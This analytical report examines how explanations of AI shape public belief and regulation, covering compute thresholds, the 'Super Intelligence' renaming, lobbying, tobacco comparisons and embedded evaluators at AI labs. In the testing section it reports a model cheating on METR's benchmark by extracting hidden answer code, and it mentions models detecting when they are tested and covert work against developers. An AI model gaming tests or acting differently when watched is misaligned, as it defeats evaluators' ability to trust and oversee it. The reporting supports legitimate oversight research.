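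People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable and feared its effect on humanity more. Tully and colleagues attribute this willingness to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical when a machine writes a love poem, and that awe makes them want to use it.

This gives companies a direct interest in keeping AI mysterious. The paper, published in the *Journal of Marketing*, advises businesses to consider targeting people who know less about AI and to emphasise its magical qualities. It also warns that "efforts to demystify AI may inadvertently reduce its appeal". The executives' answers suggest that at least some companies had not noticed this advantage, which counts against the idea that they were deliberately exploiting it.

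Chen and colleagues' results complicate the warning, because people who watched their machine video, which demystified language models, felt more positive about them than people who watched nothing. But feeling positive about AI is different from wanting to use it, and a five-minute video is different from years of accumulated knowledge. Tully and colleagues also measured what people already knew rather than teaching them anything, so people who like AI less may have learned more about it for some other reason.

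### Does "it only predicts words" lower concern?

A deflationary explanation might make people more careful about a chatbot's errors, less worried about serious harm from AI, or both. These experiments do not settle the question, because none of them measured concern about serious harm after changing how the AI was described. They also did not measure whom people blame when a system fails.

The indirect evidence suggests that both effects are possible. The machine video made people warier of contradictory answers but also more positive about language models. The increase in positive feeling was about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered small to medium. Someone who feels better about AI may worry less about it, but the question about feelings did not mention danger. In Tully and colleagues' study of 1,000 people, those who knew more about AI feared its impact on humanity less, though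 knowledge explained only about 1 percent of the variation in fear. People who know more about AI have also learned much besides the fact that it predicts words.

Many of the public's worries about AI would remain even if people believed that models only predict words. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 19 percent expected AI to be good for the economy, 17 percent for mental health and 14 percent for household utility costs. A data centre can raise electricity bills whether or not its models plan ahead. People's beliefs about how models work matter much more to whether they think a model could deceive its users or act against their wishes.

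People can also use AI while worrying about it. Rutgers summed up its report on a national survey from July and August 2026 in the title, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by randomly assigning people to be told that a chatbot only predicts words, that it can plan ahead, or nothing. They could then ask how likely people think serious harm is and have them look for errors in the chatbot's answers. The groups would need to be larger than those in the video experiments. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations nine times out of ten takes about 525 people per group, and Chen and colleagues had fewer than 120 per group in their first study and about 150 in their second.

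### Descriptions compared with use

Existing comparisons suggest that using AI and hearing it described have effects of roughly similar size on what people believe about it, though the comparisons measure slightly different things. People may still learn more from using it.

Cheng and colleagues found that people's use of AI was the strongest single predictor of whether they trusted it. Use and demographics together explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. The type of metaphor people chose explained another 3 points, and how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor sounded explained 6 more. But their measure of use counted which of eight AI tools people had heard of or used, so it partly measured awareness. The list of tools also included Anthropic, which is a company. The survey cannot show whether using AI leads people to trust it or trust leads them to use it.

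The Theta experiment is closer to a fair comparison, because Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether people rated the models before or after working with the chatbot. People who had watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities 5.83 if asked before using Theta and 5.41 if asked after. For those who had watched the tool video, the ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. Answering eight questions with Theta lowered these ratings by about as much as the companion video had raised them in the first study. The evidence is weak, since the effect was not significant across all groups combined. Theta was also wrong half the time, much more often than a good chatbot, so a better product might have had the opposite effect.

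Ratings of cognitive capacities also fell slightly between the two experiments, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, although models improved a great deal in that time. The metaphors people used for AI had already come to imply less competence over the previous period. Greater familiarity with chatbots' mistakes could explain both declines, but so could a change in what people expect of a machine. Either way, the declines are hard to reconcile with company publicity being the main influence on what people believed about AI.

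## How the explanations entered law and regulation

A law about powerful AI models has to define which models it covers, ideally before they are finished. In 2023, officials in Washington and Brussels both chose to define them by the amount of computation used in training. Their reasoning came from the scaling laws, which link more compute to lower error, and this is the clearest case of an explanation of how AI works becoming legal text.

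### From a scaling curve to a legal limit

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to identify them, though testing what they can do would be more accurate. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) as a possible threshold. The group included academics and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

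President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the number of operations in a model's training to decide which models companies had to report to the government. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to give details including how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

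In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and in New York's RAISE Act, which followed that December.

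Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a month to do 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-4 probably took about twice as many operations, though OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. The American limit therefore covered no model on sale in 2023, and the European one covered very few. Companies could easily support a rule that applied only to their future products, and small developers had no reason to object.

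The limit was convenient for the industry, but good evidence also supported it. Larger training runs had reliably produced better models, and compute is expensive, hard to hide and easy to count before training starts.

### What a compute limit catches and misses

Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training text can estimate the total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment, so

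operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens.

| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens | Operations | Above the EU limit (10²⁵)? | Above the US limits (10²⁶)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, smaller version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
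| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 15 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that shook investors' faith in Nvidia, on DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning added to the training compute, but almost certainly not enough to reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Part of the reason is that gains increasingly come from refining a trained model and from letting it use more computing power when it answers, the *International AI Safety Report* finds (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The European and Californian limits count the compute used to refine a model but not the compute it uses to answer. A user who lets a model work ten times longer on a problem may therefore get a much better result without changing the model's legal status.

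Better training methods also make a fixed limit less effective over time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the lowest estimate in the section on scaling, a developer in late 2026 can match a 2023 model that took 10²⁵ operations by using about 4 × 10²³. Companies also keep spending more on training, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵. The EU limit therefore covers more models every year, including some that are now unremarkable, while models below it keep getting more capable.

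Researchers disagree about how useful compute thresholds are. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter to find models that need a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), concluded that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. At the time, Hooker led research at Cohere, which competes with much richer labs, though a smaller company would normally benefit from a rule that covers only the biggest models.

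The case for a filter seems stronger, mainly because the alternatives also have problems. A law based on tests of ability needs someone to run the tests, and recent models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### How lawmakers have adjusted the limits

The European Commission can add a model below the 10²⁵ threshold to the systemic-risk list based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods improve.

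Under California's SB 53, a model's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based on perplexity. These would account for improvements in training methods, because a more efficient training run produces a lower loss, but they would still miss most of what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

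The weakness of compute limits has also served as an argument against regulating at all. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Newsom wrote that by focusing on the most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. The objection is sound, but it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the state covering none. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the limit of 10²⁶.

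### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

Trump had proposed the name to the UN General Assembly a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He had also polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of these polls, but "super intelligence" won a later one with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call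 AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Reporters have not established who first suggested the name. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang appeared to be leading the effort among executives and had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley worried that a public backlash against AI and data centres would slow the industry down. Nvidia's sales depend on those data centres, so Huang had an obvious reason to want a more attractive name.

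Other companies were less keen, and their representatives would not comment on the record. Some told Lawler that they would say "SI" when dealing with the government, and others did not expect the name to catch on outside it. Several executives kept saying "AI" at the White House event.

Trump's stated reason was accuracy, and he argued in the order that today's systems do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. But the order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards goals that people set. The government's term therefore includes programs that recommend films.

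The name exaggerates even by the standards of AI companies, which generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in nearly every field. Litt argued in Time (*Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, 2026) that the language around AI already emphasized intelligence too much and "artifice" too little.

In the UN speech where he renamed AI "super intelligence", Trump also promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (RTL Today, 2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures, and that Trump rejected international oversight as a "globalist scheme". Stan (2026), in *Trump renames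 AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, cites a technology columnist who thought the refusal to regulate was the real message.

"Super intelligence" was an odd choice if the purpose was to reassure people. Jason Blazakis points out in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that to people who fear AI, the term means the machine that might cause human extinction. A YouGov poll that week found that 53 percent of Americans preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

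Trump called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", but many officials still use it. Giella found "AI" on several federal websites in December, including in the names of six of the 12 science projects that the Department of Energy had announced under the heading "Super Intelligence". Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, guaranteed that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superhuman ability.

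The order has changed no one's legal duties. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress can enact. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley warns clients that federal terms may drift away from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' own rules. The new name could also confuse debates about risk. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the executive branch's new terminology means all AI.

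### Counting the ways companies influence regulation

Birhane and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to list how AI companies influence their regulators. They identified 27 mechanisms from news reports and earlier research on tobacco, oil, drugs and technology, and sorted them into five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence on knowledge and public debate | 10 | Funding research, hyping technologies, playing down risks |
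| Evading the law | 6 | Disregarding privacy law, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Influence through markets | 4 | Organising small firms to oppose a rule |
| Conflicting roles | 3 | Officials who own shares in AI companies or go to work for them |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law. They also found an argument justifying the influence in 49 of the articles. The most frequent was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, followed by complaints about "red tape", in 15. Appeals to the national interest were also common.

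The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 that seven experts had collected while meeting weekly for ten months to discuss news stories they had come across. The study's other 75 articles were Reuters reports from a systematic search, published around the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so the totals depend heavily on who chose the articles.

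Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a normal way to handle difficult judgements, but another pair of readers might have produced quite different counts.

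Birhane and colleagues write that they do not seek to measure how much capture occurs, and one of the researchers says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot draw a causal link between companies' attempts at influence and people's loss of influence. The researchers still urge policymakers and the public to treat capture as "an emergency", which goes beyond what their counts can support. Regulatory capture means that regulators consistently adopt the policies that firms want. Many of the 249 instances are attempts at influence or alleged breaches of the law, such as ignoring copyright, and these do not show that regulators were captured.

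*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 described influence over academic research. Nine mentioned companies' control of information, seven mentioned the news media, and seven mentioned the respect that officials have for prominent technologists. The experts mostly worried that the result would be weak rules or none. Seventeen people's impressions can't show how often any of this works, but a news report about a finished law would rarely reveal influence over the agenda, which was their most common answer.

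### Money for lobbying and elections

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject, so Meta's includes lobbying on issues such as children's safety and competition law.

More money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta set up separate groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both groups have other donors, but on these figures the side that wants fewer rules had about six times as much money.

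Little of this money pays for explanations of AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities.

Birhane and colleagues write that Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple each gave $1 million to Trump's campaign, but those payments went to his inauguration fund, and Apple's came from its chief executive personally. Birhane and colleagues also cite the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to groups supporting Trump in 2024. Musk had many political aims at the time, so it isn't reasonable to count all of that as spending on AI policy.

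### Economic arguments and explanations of the technology

Researchers can check claims about how models work, but claims that a rule would eliminate jobs or help China depend on different evidence, mostly forecasts. These claims can also persuade people who have no opinion about what a language model is.

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. That claim was false then and is still false. In copyright disputes, developers argue that a model learns as a reader does. In March 2025 OpenAI also warned the White House that America would lose the AI race to China if its companies could not train on protected work. That July Trump repeated both arguments, comparing AI to a person who gains knowledge from a book and adding that China does not pay for such material.

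The economic argument has gone furthest in official documents. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, opens by crediting America's lead in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). This is almost exactly the justification that Birhane and colleagues found most often. The order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require licensing.

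National security can also be a reason to restrict companies. The same order describes advanced AI as a source of new security concerns, and ten days later the government used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market.

The evidence so far suggests that economic and national-interest arguments have influenced policy more than explanations of how models work. The three most common justifications in the news articles were not about the technology, and neither were the reasons for the June order. The main exception is the compute limit, which is based on a reasonably good explanation and led to more regulation.

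The news articles may understate the role of explanations, because journalists at a summit report what ministers and executives say about growth and rivalry. Explanations could also affect which rules legislators think to propose. A legislator who believes that a chatbot looks up answers in a database may never think of proposing a rule against deception, and counting news stories would not reveal that effect.

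### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

The economic argument does not always win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors supported the measure, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions, then abandoned the compromise because she feared it would still weaken laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

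The margin overstates the opposition, because by the time of the vote the ban was clearly going to fail, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Still, senators rejected something the industry badly wanted, and they did so without disputing the industry's account of the technology. They objected because they wanted to protect children, artists and states' rights.

Trump returned to the issue in December 2025 with an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Birhane and colleagues describe this as banning state regulation, but a president cannot repeal a state's laws, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

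## What the cases share and where AI differs

The table puts the three older cases and the four AI explanations to the six questions from the first section.

| Claim | What the evidence supported | Who said it first | Who paid to spread it | What promoters knew privately | Whose decisions it changed | Would it have spread without the money? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The link between smoking and cancer is unproven | Defensible in early 1954, but not for long | Sceptical scientists | Cigarette companies | Their own scientists accepted the link | Probably smokers' | In part |
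| Fat, not sugar, causes heart disease | More against fat, but the review overstated it | Nutritionists | Sugar industry, in part | Some rat results it never disclosed | No clear effect | Yes |
| Low serotonin causes depression | Very little | Psychiatrists | Drug companies | Unknown | Patients' and doctors' | Less widely |
| It's "just autocomplete" | Fair for base models, poor for later ones | Academic critics | Hardly anyone | Unknown | No clear effect | Yes |
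| Models have "emergent" abilities and "reason" | Partly true, and more so since | Researchers, many at Google | Google, OpenAI and rivals | Unknown | Probably buyers' | Less widely |
| Scaling solves it | Strong for loss, weak for reliability | OpenAI researchers | Chip makers, cloud companies and labs | Their own loss figures | Investors' and lawmakers' | Among researchers |
| The next model may be dangerous | Mixed, with some outside confirmation | Researchers and writers | AI companies and campaign groups | Unknown | Lawmakers' and officials' | Yes |

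Researchers or writers first proposed each of the seven claims, and companies then promoted the ones that suited them. However, many of the researchers behind emergence and scaling already worked for AI companies.

Tobacco is the only case with clear evidence of deceit in the column on private knowledge. But until whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed the companies' files in the 1990s, that entry would also have been "unknown". The "unknown" entries for AI are therefore only weak evidence that AI companies have nothing to hide.

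### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021; first released in 2020) is the best-known comparison between technology companies and the tobacco industry. It argues that technology companies' funding of universities serves the same four purposes as tobacco money did. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists.

| Purpose | Tobacco | Technology |
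| --- | --- | --- |
| Look socially responsible | In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of universities that the industry's research council had supported. | Google advertised how many papers it had released on responsible AI. |
| Influence universities and events | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges over a cigarette sale to a minor. | Current or recent staff of big technology companies helped organise all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2015 to 2019. |
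| Influence research questions | The council's funders refused proposals that accepted that smoking is dangerous. | Leaked documents told Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. |
| Find receptive academics | Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties to testify against rules on second-hand smoke. | A former Google policy employee described using a professor to influence policy. |

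Some of these pairs match better than others. Helping to organise a workshop is much milder than withdrawing money as punishment. The leaked Google instruction is stronger evidence because it came from inside a company and concerned what scientists wrote, though it applied to Google's own staff, not outside academics.

The brothers also looked for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, in the published records of 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Forty-nine of the professors had written at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The brothers could establish the funding of 33 of these professors, and 19 of the 33 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When the brothers also counted student funding and past jobs, including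 internships, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie to the companies.

The 58 percent figure is imprecise because the funding of 16 professors is unknown, and the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent. A professor who received a single award years earlier also counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on company money. The companies do not seem to have singled out people who write about ethics. Among all AI professors with known funding at the four universities, 48 of 83 had received company money, which is also 58 percent.

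More importantly, "The Grey Hoodie Project" did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Barnes and Bero made that comparison for reviews of passive smoking and found a very large difference. The Grey Hoodie count shows only that technology companies were in a position to influence AI ethics research.

The paper's comparison of the Partnership on AI to the Council for Tobacco Research has the same limit. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the companies that founded the Partnership in 2016 to study AI's influence on society. Some participants concluded that nonprofit members such as the American Civil Liberties Union had no power in it and mainly made it look legitimate. The human rights group Access Now left, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. The tobacco council's distinguished advisers lent it respectability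 in a similar way. But unlike the council's first board, which had no known critics, the Partnership admitted some, who could leave and say why. The paper also gives no evidence that the Partnership steered research away from a dangerous question, which was the most harmful thing the council did.

### Objections to the comparison

Computer scientists who saw early drafts objected that peer review would protect the field from bias. The brothers answered that medicine also had peer review, and that public health researchers had not considered it a solution. They are right, as the research on passive smoking showed.

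A better objection is that the comparison persuades partly through readers' dislike of tobacco companies. The brothers say they chose it partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco money, because academics had been defensive without it. Readers may well pay more attention as a result. But they would react just as strongly if technology funding did no harm, so their reaction isn't evidence of harm.

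The brothers acknowledge that they cannot prove intent, that four elite universities may not be typical and that people generally think technology has done more good than harm. According to the New Statesman, Mohamed Abdalla, who once interned at Google, did not think the company had a malicious plan and worried instead about how it operated. News coverage was less careful. A 2021 headline read "Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar" and went on, "Ah, yes, Big Tobacco all over again".

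### How much AI research industry pays for

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examines the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of the papers, roughly five times as many as industry did.

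These figures understate industry's role. They include only funding that a paper acknowledges, and studies that count authors' employers get higher numbers. The fall after 2020 may be partly because companies had begun publishing research themselves instead of at conferences. The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Industry-funded papers had influence out of proportion to their number. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of them were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. They also cited newer work and cited other industry-funded papers slightly more often. Companies may have paid for better research, supplied computers that universities lacked or chosen scientists who were already prominent, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. All three would give industry more influence over which questions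 the field pursues.

No study reviewed for this report shows that industry-funded AI papers reach more favourable conclusions. Researchers could test this with the method of the soft drink study, in which people rated each conclusion without knowing who had paid for the research. They could apply it, for example, to papers on whether models reason or how much text they memorise. So far, there is evidence that industry money is concentrated in influential AI research, but not of a funding effect like the one found in research on passive smoking.

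The Grey Hoodie figures have changed in retelling. The Grey Hoodie Project found that 10 of 17 commentaries (59 percent) on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with financial ties to the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas describe this as 59 percent of papers on ethical and societal implications in "top AI journals", which sounds like a much larger body of evidence.

### Where the tobacco comparison weakens

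By the early 1960s, Reynolds was publicly disputing a claim that its own chemist thought the evidence overwhelmingly supported. But researchers inside AI companies often don't know the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, reports that METR and Anthropic researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. This greatly weakens the analogy as a charge of deceit, because companies can't conceal an answer they don't have. This uncertainty matters less for narrow facts that a company can look up, such as how much Bengali was in PaLM's training data.

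Real uncertainty also makes it easier for a company to shape a story, because it can choose which part of an honest estimate to publish instead of manufacturing doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

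This is the closest AI equivalent to the gap between public and private statements in the tobacco files, but the gap is small. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess but left out the company's uncertainty. The sentence also made Anthropic's AI sound less powerful, the opposite of what critics of AI hype would predict, though Anthropic had a reason to understate the figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

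AI companies also contradict one another, whereas the cigarette companies agreed in 1953 not to compete over health. Apple's researchers questioned rivals' reasoning models, and Nvidia's chief executive publicly opposed Anthropic's call to slow down. Companies that disagree this openly would struggle to maintain a single false account of what models can do or how dangerous they are. The analogy is stronger where their interests coincide. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, and rival developers make similar arguments that training on copyrighted work is lawful.

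A tobacco executive who called cigarettes deadly would have helped the people suing the company, but an AI executive who calls the next model dangerous may impress investors. An AI company can therefore gain from publicising harm as well as from denying it, so the conflict of interest remains, though it works differently. A warning that puts little of the company's business at risk has something in common with the "Frank Statement", in which the cigarette companies accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility". Warnings that could seriously hurt the business have no real counterpart in the tobacco case, since no cigarette company asked for the government to have the power to block its products, as Anthropic's chief executive did in November.

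### What quick tests can settle

Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so smokers could not quickly discover that the tobacco companies were wrong. But outsiders can often check claims about AI in days. They found the flaw in Apple's river-crossing puzzles within days and exposed the false claim about Bengali almost as quickly.

Testing has become harder as models have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

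Even a perfect test of what a model can do would not show whether many popular explanations of how it works are correct. Trials showed that antidepressants help some patients without showing that those patients lacked serotonin. Similarly, solving a hard problem shows that a model can solve it, but not whether its written steps describe how it did so. The speed of testing therefore weakens the analogy much more for claims about what models can do than for claims about how they work.

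The comparison is weakest for "just autocomplete". Critics, investors who oppose regulation and social scientists all use versions of the idea, often to support opposite conclusions. No single industry pays to promote it, and there is no obvious set of files that would reveal a plan. Interests can still affect who repeats the phrase and which version they choose, but anyone looking for a campaign behind it probably won't find one.

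In one respect, AI is harder for independent scientists to study than tobacco was. Anyone could buy a pack of cigarettes and analyse the smoke, as Wynder and his colleagues did for their mouse experiments. The leading AI companies sell access to their models but keep the weights and training data private, so outside researchers need a company's permission for the most important work. The Abdallas point out that academics who want to do critical research must expose themselves to a conflict of interest to get that permission.

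### Disclosure and internal documents

The obvious remedy is to disclose who paid. The Abdallas want all researchers to post their complete funding online, including past affiliations. They could not establish direct company funding for 118 of the 267 professors. Disclosure would also have helped in a case they cite, in which Google's Eric Schmidt quoted a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

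Disclosure would do little about the popular explanations of AI, because companies mostly promote those under their own names. Readers of Anthropic's study of Claude already know that Anthropic sells Claude. Disclosure also doesn't remove bias. The Abdallas therefore suggest separating research on AI ethics from computer science departments and holding it to a stricter code, so that scientists could still take company money for technical problems. That would protect research on ethics, but not research on technical questions that also matter to public understanding, such as whether models plan ahead or reason.

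In the tobacco case, internal documents established that the companies had deceived the public, but only after decades. AI has no comparable archive. The leaked Google instructions are a fragment, and OpenAI chose when to publish its loss record. The antitrust suit over the slowdown may eventually open more files. For now, the closest thing to access comes from outside evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting to their offices in late 2026.

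### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, the danger depends partly on the company's own controls, and a model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluation, but the reasons are sound.

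On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, whose terms differ considerably from those at Anthropic.

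| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact non-public information; METR can say that it did, and whether its findings depended on what was removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
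| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and safety tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These arrangements go well beyond what outsiders had before. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

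Anthropic removed nothing from that review, although it could have. It then redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in the November study of AI research, where METR had stronger rights. The difference is probably due to METR's deeper access in the later study, which gave Anthropic more to redact. The earlier reviewers had only the company's internal risk report, while the later team also had internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews.

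Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. METR could still publish its main conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also published a benchmark analysis that gave 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers can examine that analysis, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest.

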